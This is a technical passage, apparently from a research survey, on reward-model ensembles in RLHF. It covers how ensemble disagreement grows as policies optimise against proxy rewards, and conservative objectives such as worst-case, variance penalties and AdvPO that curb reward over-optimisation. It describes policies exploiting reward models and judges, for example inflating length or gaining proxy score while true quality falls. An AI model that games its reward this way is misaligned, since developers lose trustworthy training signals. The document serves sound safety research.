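A developer could in principle sample answers before training, score them with every member of the ensemble, and forecast the expected variance for any penalty. Estimates of reward gains typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but more slowly when the penalty was weak, because a few high-reward samples then carry nearly all the weight. The forecast also misses kinds of answer too rare to appear in the sample, where distance should matter most.

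### An answer with one feature

In the simplest example, an answer has a single feature φ, such as its level of detail, shifted and scaled to have a standard normal distribution under the starting policy. Member i scores the answer θᵢφ. Across the ensemble, the weights θᵢ have mean 1 and variance s², so the scores have mean φ and variance s²φ².

Optimising the average multiplies the starting density, which is proportional to e^(−φ²/2), by e^(ηφ). Completing the square gives

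−φ²/2 + ηφ = −(φ − η)²/2 + η²/2

so φ is still normal with a variance of 1, but its mean has moved from 0 to η. The average of φ² is then 1 + η², and the KL divergence between the two distributions is η²/2. This gives

E_η[V] = s²(1 + η²) = s²(1 + 2KL)

The covariance rule gives the same answer, since the covariance of s²φ² and φ is 2s²η, the derivative of s²(1 + η²).

With weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, s² is 0.02. The expected variance starts at 0.02, triples to 0.06 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and would reach 0.42 at 10 nats. The members differ only in how much reward they give for extra detail. Because all five weights are positive, every member scores the more detailed answer higher, so the rank correlation between any two members stays at exactly 1 while the variance rises.

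These figures depend on where the members' scores coincide, which comparisons alone can't determine. In the example, the scores coincide at the starting policy's average level of detail. Suppose the developer had instead centred them on answers one standard deviation more detailed, perhaps because the training comparisons contained such answers. The expected variance would then start at 2s², fall to s² at half a nat and return to 2s² at 2 nats, although the policy and every preference would be the same. An early fall in variance can therefore reflect the choice of reference answers, and the variances of two runs are comparable only if the developer centres the scores in the same way.

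The example makes several simplifications:

- The score rises in a straight line without limit. Real answers have a maximum length, and a neural network's scores may level off, so the variance may level off too.
- The spread of the policy's answers never changes. A real policy often comes to write more similar answers, which reduces any covariance between reward and variance.
- The members' average is exactly right about detail, so the example has no shared error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, the average score from four evaluators kept rising while the policy's accuracy on mathematics problems fell.
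- The policy gets the largest possible reward for its KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to this limit on summarisation and safety tasks, while PPO and two other common training methods fell well short of it.

The last point makes the factor of 1 + 2KL a poor guide to a PPO run. Much of the change in the policy may have little to do with the reward. The variance will be lower than the formula gives if the members agree about those changes, and could be higher if they disagree. The dependence on the covariance should carry over to PPO, but the exact rate should not.

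### The experiments with 25 reward models

The most direct evidence that disagreement rises during policy training comes from T5 reward models trained by Eisenstein and colleagues. For each combination of three model sizes and three tasks, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining seeds. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. In all nine combinations, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, so accuracy would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing among the models.

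The team then trained summarisation policies with PPO and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models every 2,000 steps. On average, the correlation fell during training. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak and was lower for pairs of models with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one. Both patterns fit the distance explanation, since a weak penalty lets the policy move further and separately pretrained models can extrapolate in more varied ways.

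Prompt offsets and differences in scale can't explain the fall in correlation, because they don't change rankings. But the correlation could have fallen because the policy's summaries became more alike in quality, without any increase in intra-ensemble variance. Reporting how widely each model's scores varied across the summaries of one post would have helped to rule this out. Intra-ensemble variance can also grow without a fall in correlation, as in the one-feature example, where it triples while the correlation stays at 1. The fall in correlation is good evidence that the models' rankings diverged, but it doesn't measure how much intra-ensemble variance grew.

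Best-of-n gives a clearer view of selection. One reward model chose the best of n summaries, and the other models then scored its choice. The average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models were:

| Summaries to choose from | Model that made the choice | Models with the same pretraining seed | Models with other pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
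| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The gap between the first and last columns of scores grows from 0.15 with two summaries to 0.53 with 64, but it hardly changes as a share of the total gain. The gain measured by models with other pretraining seeds is 76% of the chooser's gain at both n = 2 and n = 64. For models with the same seed, it is about 90% at n = 2 and 89% at n = 64.

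Selection alone would produce a constant share if two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution across a prompt's answers. Each extra point from the model choosing the answer then predicts the same fraction of a point from the other model, however high the score. The gap can therefore widen without the models becoming less reliable on the chosen summaries. They may have been overrating by the same proportion all along, with stronger selection increasing the amount. By the usual formula, choosing from 64 samples gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and all 64 are answers that policy could readily write. PPO can move much further from the starting policy, so distance could have a larger effect there.

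The gap doesn't shrink steadily with model size. With 64 summaries, models with other pretraining seeds showed 80% of the gain for the 220-million-parameter models, 74% for the 770-million-parameter models and 76% for the largest. On the assistant task, where the largest n was 32, the figure for the largest models was 81%.

### Larger models and newer judges

More recent work on larger models has mostly compared reward models or judges that different developers built separately, which differ in far more than their random seed. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed that a policy can produce answers that one large reward model scores highly and another scores low, even when the one giving the high score has 340 billion parameters. But they trained the policy to look for such answers, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces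 them.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also rewards policies for producing disagreement. On held-out prompts, the mean ensemble variance rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139, and the median from 0.0024 to 0.0057. The covariance rule predicts the direction of this change, because the covariance of V with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. The size of the rise was harder to predict, and the rise was uneven. Comparisons with enough disagreement to fall in the original top 10% became 3.4 times as common, and those in the original top 1% became 11.2 times as common. Although the average rose, the trained policies produced no more disagreement than the original ones on nearly a third of prompts.

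*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a closer parallel from ordinary training. A language-model judge scored answers to medical questions against written criteria, and a stronger judge from another model family provided the gold reward. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold reward peaked at 31%. By step 600 the training judge's score had reached 72%, and the gap between the judges had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. If we treat the judges as a two-member ensemble, the variance between their average scores is a quarter of the squared gap, so it grew by a factor of about 2.3. A constant difference in strictness may explain part of the original gap, but it can't explain why the gap widened.

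Selection also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several judges, keeping the scoring criteria fixed. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. Training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge raised this to 97%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised it to only 16%. Each policy moved towards what its own judge rewarded. But all the judges for which the study gives lengths pushed the policy towards longer answers when nothing else restrained it, so the policies moved partly in the same direction.

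The gap does not always widen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated on answers from four other models estimated the probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The covariance rule applies here too, with the judge's error in place of V. The average error stays constant if high-reward answers are no more overrated than low-reward ones, and calibration is meant to make this roughly true. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, so the policy was optimised against the judge less than the number of steps suggests.

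## How the training objective changes the growth of variance

Policy training needs one reward per answer, so a developer with an ensemble has to combine the members' scores. By the covariance rule, the method the developer chooses affects how disagreement changes, because different methods reward different answers.

### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Coste and colleagues compared three objectives:

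- Mean optimisation trains the policy on the average score, r̄.
- Worst-case optimisation trains it on the lowest of the members' scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation trains it on r̄ − λV, where V is the intra-ensemble variance and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

The table applies them to answers A and B from earlier. The last two columns use η = 5 and the same starting policy as before, which has an expected variance of 0.398.

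| Objective | Reward for A | Reward for B | Share of B after training | Expected variance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.3 | 82% | 0.638 |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.158 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.222 | 75% | 0.590 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.912 | 40% | 0.325 |

Ranking by the minimum score discards the first member's score of 3.0 for B and puts A first. The variance penalty puts A first only if λ is above about 0.40, where the penalty on B's extra variance cancels its lead of 0.3. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores, and doubling every score would halve it to 0.20. A value of λ from one paper is therefore of little use for another ensemble.

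Coste and colleagues justify worst-case optimisation by noting that the lowest score cannot be too high as long as at least one member, which can differ from answer to answer, does not overrate the answer. The objective also has no weight to tune, though it can be so cautious that performance suffers. Later papers, including *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), have adopted both conservative objectives.

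Prompt offsets can change which answer the variance penalty favours, just as they can for the minimum. If we subtract 2 from both the first member's scores, the variance becomes 0.66 for A and 0.056 for B. With λ = 0.5, A now gets 0.27 and B gets 0.872, so the penalised score favours B even though no member has changed its preference. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) corrects for this in the worst-case objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities imply a reward. The paper trains several such policies. Before taking the minimum, it centres each policy's implied rewards using answers to the same prompt that were held out of that policy's training.

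Hahami and colleagues showed that one formula connects all three objectives:

r̃ = −β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k]

This is a soft minimum, which gives more weight to low scores. It approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals r̄ − V/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

B's scores are far from normally distributed, and the two versions rank A and B differently. With β = 1, the full formula gives 0.990 for A and 1.036 for B, whereas the matching penalty of λ = 0.5 puts A ahead. The variance penalty treats a score far above the average the same as one equally far below it. This is statistically crude but may suit policy training, which pushes the policy towards answers that some member overrates. However, the penalty can be too strong. Once λ exceeds about 1.03, B's reward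 falls below 0.5, the lowest score any member gave it, and no weighted average of the five scores could be that low.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, which would leave no λ to tune. Coste and colleagues often used a KL weight of 0.01, which would give λ = 50, while their experiments used 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, A would get a reward of 0 and B a reward of −37.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β need not equal the KL weight, so in practice a developer still has to choose λ. Afrin and Shihab likewise don't consider any single way of combining the scores correct, because each way is sensitive to different errors.

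### The effect on growth

For uncertainty-weighted optimisation, the covariance rule becomes

dE_η[V]/dη = Cov_η(V, r̄) − λVar_η(V)

The second term is never positive, so at any given policy the penalty slows or reverses the growth of the expected variance. The penalty has the most effect when the ensemble members disagree much more about some answers than others. If they disagreed equally about every answer, it would lower all the rewards by the same amount and change nothing.

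The one-feature example shows how far the variance can still rise. There the average score is φ, the level of detail, and the variance is s²φ². Optimising φ − λs²φ² gives a policy in which φ is normal with mean η/c and variance 1/c, where c = 1 + 2ηλs². The expected variance is then

E_η[V] = s²(η²/c² + 1/c)

As η grows, the variance levels off at 1/(4λ²s²). With s² = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 50, or 2,500 times the starting value, so the penalty would hardly matter in any realistic run. With λ = 5, the limit is 0.5, or 25 times the starting value. At that point the policy stops adding detail, even though all five members still give higher scores for more detail.

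Worst-case optimisation has no such limit in this example. The five weights run from 0.8 to 1.2, so the lowest score for an answer with above-average detail is 0.8φ, which keeps rising as detail increases. The policy moves in the same direction as under the mean, but a little more slowly. If the lowest weight were −0.1, the worst-case reward would fall as soon as detail rose above average, so training would not favour adding more. The minimum therefore stops the policy when one member gives detail a negative weight, while the variance penalty can stop it even when all the weights are positive but differ in size.

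In the idealised solution, the weight β of a KL penalty sets η = 1/β, so it determines how far the policy moves along the path defined by the reward. Unlike the other two, a KL penalty doesn't favour improvements the ensemble agrees on over those it disagrees about.

This matters when comparing objectives, because a variance penalty also reduces how far the policy moves. In the one-feature example, the expected variance is s²(1 + 2KL) under mean optimisation and s²(1 + 2KL − log c) under the penalty. With λ = 5 and η = 5, the penalty lowers the expected variance by 74%, from 0.52 to 0.135, but it also lowers the KL divergence from 12.5 nats to 3.2. Mean optimisation stopped at 3.2 nats would have a variance of 0.149, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the policy moving less.

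The penalty reduces variance more when the policy can also gain reward in a way the members agree on. Suppose that answers also vary in accuracy, independently of detail, and that all the members reward accuracy equally. With the same settings, the penalised policy becomes much more accurate and only moderately more detailed. Its expected variance is 0.135 at a KL divergence of 15.7 nats, compared with 0.334 under mean optimisation at the same divergence. A developer has to compare variances with and without the penalty at equal KL divergence to find out whether the penalty has steered a real policy away from disputed answers or only slowed its change.

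### The first measurements

Coste and colleagues published the first measurements of how the objective changes the growth of variance. Their policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. They fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and used it to generate two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair. In one version of the data, they reversed a quarter of these labels. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on each version and ran PPO for 3,000 steps.

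| Training labels | Starting variance | Growth under mean optimisation | Growth under uncertainty-weighted optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Small | Almost threefold | Relatively small |
| 25% reversed | Much higher | About 2.5-fold | About 20%, with λ = 0.1 |

Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

Reversed labels add aleatoric uncertainty, yet they also raised the ensemble's starting variance. All five members were trained on the same reversed labels, so the extra disagreement must come from differences in how they fit the noise under different random seeds. This is a reason not to treat ensemble variance as a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty.

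The growth factors may understate the change in real disagreement, because the variance in the paper's formula includes prompt offsets. If constant offsets made up half of the starting variance, removing them would turn a 2.5-fold rise into a fourfold one and a 20% rise into a 40% one, but the contrast between the two objectives would remain.

A policy trained to keep variance low tends to have low variance whether or not its answers are good, so the gold scores matter more than the variance. Without a KL penalty, both conservative objectives reduced over-optimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. With a KL weight of 0.01, they prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels also remained stable.

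The choice of objective mattered much less for best-of-n than for PPO. With a quarter of the labels reversed, Coste and colleagues compared each ensemble method with single reward models, counting how often its answer had the higher gold score. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, the win rates were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. For PPO with 7-million-parameter reward models, they were 50.8%, 57.9% and 59.0%. For PPO with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean won 56.2% of the time and the variance penalty 63.1%. Averaging therefore produced nearly all of the final benefit for best-of-n, though optimising the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels. The worst-case and variance-penalty objectives added more under PPO, which can move the policy much further.

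These results leave several gaps:

- Coste and colleagues did not plot the variance under worst-case optimisation. The gold scores suggest that it also held the policy back from disputed answers, but they don't show by how much.
- They averaged their main PPO comparison of gold scores over three seeds, but used one seed for their other PPO plots, which would include the variance plot. A threefold rise is unlikely to be chance, but the exact ratios could differ in another run.
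- The 20% rise comes from λ = 0.1, while the win rates are for λ = 0.5. The team found that performance changed little across reasonable values of λ, but the variance might change more.
- They report growth over the course of training, not at equal KL divergence.

The last gap is the most serious, because the penalised policy might have had lower variance partly by moving less from its starting point. Its better gold score doesn't rule this out, since stopping earlier can also improve the gold score of a policy that would otherwise over-optimise. The main gold comparison doesn't hold the KL penalty constant either, because the team used the KL weight that gave each method its best final result. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the rest.

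Coste and colleagues' KL values for PPO, which they usually plot up to 150, are not comparable with the 8.4 nats they reached by best-of-n, so even a plot against their own KL measure would need some care. For PPO, they estimated the divergence as the average of half the squared log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This estimate is accurate when the policies are close, but it gives 50 for an answer with a log ratio of 10.

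The answers show a limit of the method. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter, far less repetitive answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when the airport is about 14 miles south.

### Penalising the standard deviation

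Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. Their reward is r̄ − β₂(u − ū), where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores for the current answer and ū is the average of u over all the answers seen so far. Including ū keeps the reward near its usual level. It doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward, because at any moment ū is the same for every answer.

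Doubling all the scores doubles both r̄ and u, so a given β₂ has the same effect on any scale, unlike λ. But the standard-deviation penalty is weaker at long distances. In the one-feature example the standard deviation is s|φ|, so the reward for above-average detail is (1 − β₂s)φ. The penalty only reduces the slope, much as the minimum does, so with s² = 0.02 the policy keeps adding detail unless β₂ exceeds about 7.

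One argument for penalising uncertainty starts from a weakness of the KL penalty. The penalty for a single answer is proportional to the log ratio, which can be small or even negative for a poor answer that the current policy rarely writes. If the reward model overrates such an answer, the KL penalty does little to offset the error. Ensemble disagreement, however, should be high because the answer is unfamiliar.

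To test the penalty, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts against an ensemble of five adapters, with and without the penalty, using four seeds. A 6-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Without the penalty, the policy over-optimised significantly, even though the adapters had been trained to differ. With the penalty, uncertainty stayed within a moderate range, the over-optimisation disappeared, and the gold reward was higher, although the ensemble's average score was lower.

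We would expect a lower proxy score when the objective includes a second term, and here it accompanied better summaries. A developer who judged the run by the proxy reward would have chosen the wrong policy. But Zhai and colleagues also point out that the penalty discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, and they warn that it may penalize good answers close to the training data too heavily.

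The team also reports higher gold rewards than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence on this task. This helps with the question of distance, but the ordinary runs used a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison changed the reward model as well as the objective. The test with and without the penalty is therefore cleaner evidence.

### The criticism of per-answer penalties

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0, while another gives them 0 and 2. Worst-case optimisation takes each answer's score from whichever model rates it lower, so a policy that writes both answers equally often gets a reward of 0. Yet either model alone would give that policy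 an average of 1, because no single model in the ensemble scores both answers 0.

Their alternative, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), looks for one pessimistic reward function and applies it to all of the policy's answers. It uses a single reward model, whose last layer multiplies a list of features e by a list of weights. The method considers all weights within a certain distance of the fitted ones and picks those that are worst for the current policy as a whole. For each separate answer, the largest possible error is

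b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b sets the size of the region and M summarises the features of the training answers. A per-answer penalty averages this quantity over the policy's answers. AdvPO first averages the features and then applies the formula once. The result can't be larger, because errors that would raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others partly cancel.

AdvPO also subtracts the average features of a set of reference answers, such as the preferred answers in the dataset, from those of the policy's answers. It therefore penalises only uncertainty about how the policy's answers differ on average from good ones, which is meant to prevent excessive caution.

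M includes the two answers in each training pair separately, although a comparison gives information only about the difference between them. If all the training answers share a feature, M will therefore indicate that the feature's weight is well known, even though no comparison has tested it. An ensemble might reveal this uncertainty through disagreement if its members happened to settle on different weights.

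In a test with 7-billion-parameter policies and no KL penalty, uncertainty rose significantly under PPO but stayed stable under AdvPO, which also kept the gold reward high. Uncertainty here means the quantity in the formula above, not ensemble variance. The stability is partly a result of tuning, because Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the region both to stabilise uncertainty and to give a high validation reward.

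They then trained policies on human preferences and compared the answers in pairs, using GPT-4 and, where it was inconsistent or declared a tie, human annotators:

| AdvPO compared with | Wins and losses on assistant prompts | Wins and losses on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| Per-answer penalty with AdvPO's own uncertainty measure | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
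| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

AdvPO beat the per-answer penalties, but much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers, since removing them hurt its performance badly. The paper doesn't report the most direct test of the criticism, which would compare AdvPO without reference answers to the per-answer penalty with the same uncertainty measure. The mathematical point about pessimism is correct, but the experiments don't establish that it explains AdvPO's better answers.

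*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model by training it to score the policy's answers low relative to a reference policy's, while still fitting the preference data. The paper argues that adding a KL penalty then makes training too pessimistic. Coste and colleagues found that PPO needed a small KL penalty even with a conservative objective, but their reward models stayed fixed while the policy changed. Training may depend less on the penalty when the reward model keeps adapting to the policy.

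Some newer work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises scores within a group of answers. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, one overrated answer raises the group's average to 9.0. A good answer then falls below the average and gets a training signal of −0.15, while the overrated one gets +1.66.

Standardising can also cancel a penalty. In a group containing only A and B, the answer with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap. A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 would produce the same update as the mean alone, and one with λ = 0.5 would produce the opposite update. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, but the results from PPO may still not carry over to GRPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the adversarial approach to GRPO and names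 AdvPO as the closest earlier method.

### Weighting the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues leave the average score as it is and multiply the KL penalty for each answer by that answer's variance. The policy can then move freely towards answers that the members agree about, but pays more for making a disputed answer more likely. The objective is

average of [r̄ − βV log(π/π₀)]

The paper says that the best policy is proportional to π₀e^(r̄/(βV)) and so favours answers with a high ratio of reward to variance. This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every reward should not change the best policy. With β = 1 and the scores of A and B, a policy that follows the formula almost always writes A. After subtracting 1.1 from both average scores, it writes B more than 99% of the time. The correct solution replaces r̄ with r̄ − m, where m is chosen so that the probabilities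 add up to 1, and includes a constant factor that doesn't affect the argument. The experiments optimised the objective directly, so this error doesn't affect their results.

In the experiment with an ensemble, the team trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. Ten reward models with about 2 billion parameters each provided the scores, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward. The average gold reward was 0.34 with the weighted penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one, not a significant difference. But only 5% of the weighted policies did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

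The paper reports that the variance of the gold reward across the 80 policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. This variance measures how much the outcome differs between training runs, not how much the reward models disagree about an answer. So the experiment shows that the objective made training more predictable, but it does not show whether the objective slowed the growth of intra-ensemble variance.

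Multiplying by the variance can also change the overall strength of the KL penalty. In the printed algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1. If the average variance is well above 1, the weighted policy must stay closer to the starting policy, which alone would make its results more uniform. This effect could be large in the team's tests with score ranges from a language model, where a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33. An ordinary KL penalty of the same average strength would have been a useful comparison.

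### A cautious stage before online training

All these methods restrain the policy while it trains against the reward models. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of restraining it beforehand. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online on mathematics problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured the true reward by whether the final answer was correct.

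| β in the first stage | Average disagreement (standard deviation) | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Policies trained more cautiously in the first stage produced more disagreement among the reward models and, by the paper's measure, exploited them earlier and to a greater extent. Yet the most cautious policy's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. If this result holds, staying close to that data is not enough to keep disagreement low.

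The evidence is weak, however. With three conditions, this exact order would arise by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance is not justified. The weight of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in both stages. Sahoo and colleagues propose that caution narrows the range of the policy's answers, but their measure of that range barely differed across the three conditions (0.81 to 0.82). Their proof also contradicts the proposition it is meant to support, because it shows that the range widens as β rises.

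The measure of damage has a more basic flaw. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their own starting values, subtracts the true ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For the least cautious policy, the difference fell to about −3 million, which suggests that the policy had solved none of the problems in the first evaluation and that the calculation divided by almost zero. Any later correct answer would then make the difference large and negative, and the measure would count no damage at that step. The low figure of 31.1 may therefore be a poor indication of how much that policy exploited the reward models. The disagreement figures don't depend on this calculation, but they rose by only 16% between the least and most cautious conditions, and an ensemble of three gives a rough estimate of disagreement.

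## What growing variance says about the reliability of the reward

In practice, a developer can't safely conclude that the proxy reward has become less reliable when variance within the ensemble rises during a run, or that the reward's error is small when variance is low. The members' scores contain two kinds of error, and only one of them makes the members disagree. Singha's training method assumes that the size of the error in a reward never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. Under that assumption, the error must be small wherever uncertainty is low, but it need not be large wherever uncertainty is high, because it can be well below its limit.

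### Shared and member-specific error

Suppose the developer has already removed prompt offsets. Member i's score for an answer is then

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

where q is the gold reward, c is the shared error and uᵢ is the member-specific error. If all five members overrate flattery by half a point, that half point belongs to c. If the third member alone gives extra credit for exclamation marks, the extra credit belongs to u₃. Assume that c and the member-specific errors vary independently from answer to answer, that each averages zero, and that the member-specific errors all have the same variance, Var(u).

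Afrin and Shihab use this model to compare the error in the average score with the disagreement between members. The error in the average score is c + ū, where ū is the average of the k member-specific errors. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k but does nothing to the shared error, so

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

Disagreement depends on how far each member's score lies from the average:

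rᵢ − r̄ = (q + c + uᵢ) − (q + c + ū) = uᵢ − ū

The gold reward and the shared error both cancel. The expected square of uᵢ − ū is Var(u) − Var(u)/k, which gives

expected intra-ensemble variance = (k − 1)/k × Var(u)

Two ensembles of five members show how far apart these quantities can be:

| Shared variance | Member-specific variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
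|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ensemble whose members share no error has ten times as much disagreement as the ensemble whose members do, but its average score has only a fifth of the error variance. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate average score.

When a policy trains on the average score, the covariance rule implies that the average overstatement of quality grows at a rate of Cov(r̄ − q, r̄) as η increases. If the error is unrelated to quality, this covariance is the error variance of the average score. Overstatement would therefore start to grow about five times as fast with the ensemble whose members nearly agree.

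Adding members to the ensemble widens the gap between their disagreement and the error left in their average score. If 50 members share no error and each has a specific error with variance 1, the expected disagreement is 0.98, while the error variance of the average is 0.02. Nearly all the disagreement comes from errors that averaging removes. If the policy trains on one member's score instead, all of that member's specific error stays in the reward, so disagreement is more informative about a single reward model than about an ensemble's average.

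The developer can still use disagreement to estimate the member-specific part of the average's error. Dividing the intra-ensemble variance by k − 1 gives Var(u)/k on average, which is 0.2 for the second ensemble in the table. Under the assumptions above, this is a lower bound on the error variance, since any shared error adds to it. The developer can't tell from disagreement how far above this bound the true error variance lies.

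### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

A better statistic than variance would not solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can determine the shared error without further assumptions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero across answers. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that the shared error is c − h instead of c. Each member's score is then

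(q + h) + (c − h) + uᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

which is the score it gave before. The two possibilities differ in which answers are good, but they produce identical scores for every answer from every member. A developer who has only the scores can't tell them apart by variance, by rank correlation or by how either changes during training.

The one-feature example makes this concrete. The members' average score is φ, the level of detail, and the members' weights on detail have a variance of 0.02. Suppose first that more detail always helps, so the gold reward is also φ. Then suppose that detail helps only up to a point, with a gold reward of φ − 0.25(φ² − 1). The added term averages zero under the starting policy, as the proof requires. Training on the average score produces the following:

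| KL divergence (nats) | Expected variance | Gold reward if detail always helps | Gold reward if detail helps up to a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.74 | 6 | −3 |

The variance column is the same in both cases. If people tire of detail, over-optimisation begins at 2 nats, but the ensemble's scores can't be used to detect where it begins.

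The developer can get around the proof by obtaining outside evidence about quality, such as human judgements or an exact check of the answer, or by assuming something about the structure of the errors. CARE, a method Afrin and Shihab include in their tests, assumes that the scores are a mixture of quality and a few shared confounding factors. It can recover quality without gold labels, but only if the real errors have that structure.

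### How variance and gold reward can move

The covariance rule shows why the two quantities need not move together. Putting the gold reward in place of V gives

dE_η[q]/dη = Cov_η(q, r̄)

Gold reward rises as long as the better answers tend to get the higher average scores, among the answers the policy currently writes. Variance rises as long as the higher-scoring answers are also the more disputed ones. Neither condition implies the other, so all four combinations are possible:

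| | Gold reward rises | Gold reward falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance rises** | Members agree that a change is an improvement but not on its size | Some members overrate a flaw by enough to raise the average |
| **Variance stays flat** | Members value a real improvement about equally | Members overrate the same flaw about equally |

Growing variance can warn of an unreliable reward when only some members of the ensemble overrate a flaw, because the members disagree more as the policy exploits it. Coste and colleagues observed both growing variance and overoptimization when they trained a policy on the average score of reward models fitted to noisy labels. Their variance penalty reduced both.

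In the one-feature example, variance and true quality rise together if detail always helps. After 10 nats, the variance is 21 times its starting value and the gold reward has risen by about 4.5. Dividing the variance by k − 1 and taking the square root gives a typical member-specific error of about 0.3 in the average score, which is small compared with the gain. The members' estimates of the improvement may differ, with one at 3.6 points and another at 5.4, but all correctly show an improvement. A penalty on variance would needlessly hold this policy back.

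When the members overrate the same flaw equally, the answers get worse while the average score rises and their scores stay close together. In the same example, if all five members give detail a weight of exactly 1 but detail helps only up to a point, the variance is zero throughout and the gold reward still falls after 2 nats.

The rule also shows that error alone doesn't make gold reward fall. If the error in the average score is uncorrelated with quality, then Cov(q, r̄) equals the variance of q, which can't be negative. Gold reward falls only if the average error tends to be higher for worse answers, strongly enough to make this covariance negative. A large variance among the members' scores doesn't show whether the error has this pattern.

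The calculation above treats shared and member-specific errors as independent, but unfamiliar answers might tend to produce large errors of both kinds. If so, disagreement would be an indirect sign of shared error, and the inference could still hold. Only experiments with an outside measure of quality can show how strongly disagreement and shared error are linked.

### Disagreement and error on fixed answers

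Gleave and Irving measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error on pairs of summaries. They used a reward model trained on all the available human labels as the source of truth, then trained ensembles on labels sampled from its predictions, so they had the correct preference probability for every pair. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives the paper's conclusion that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in error.

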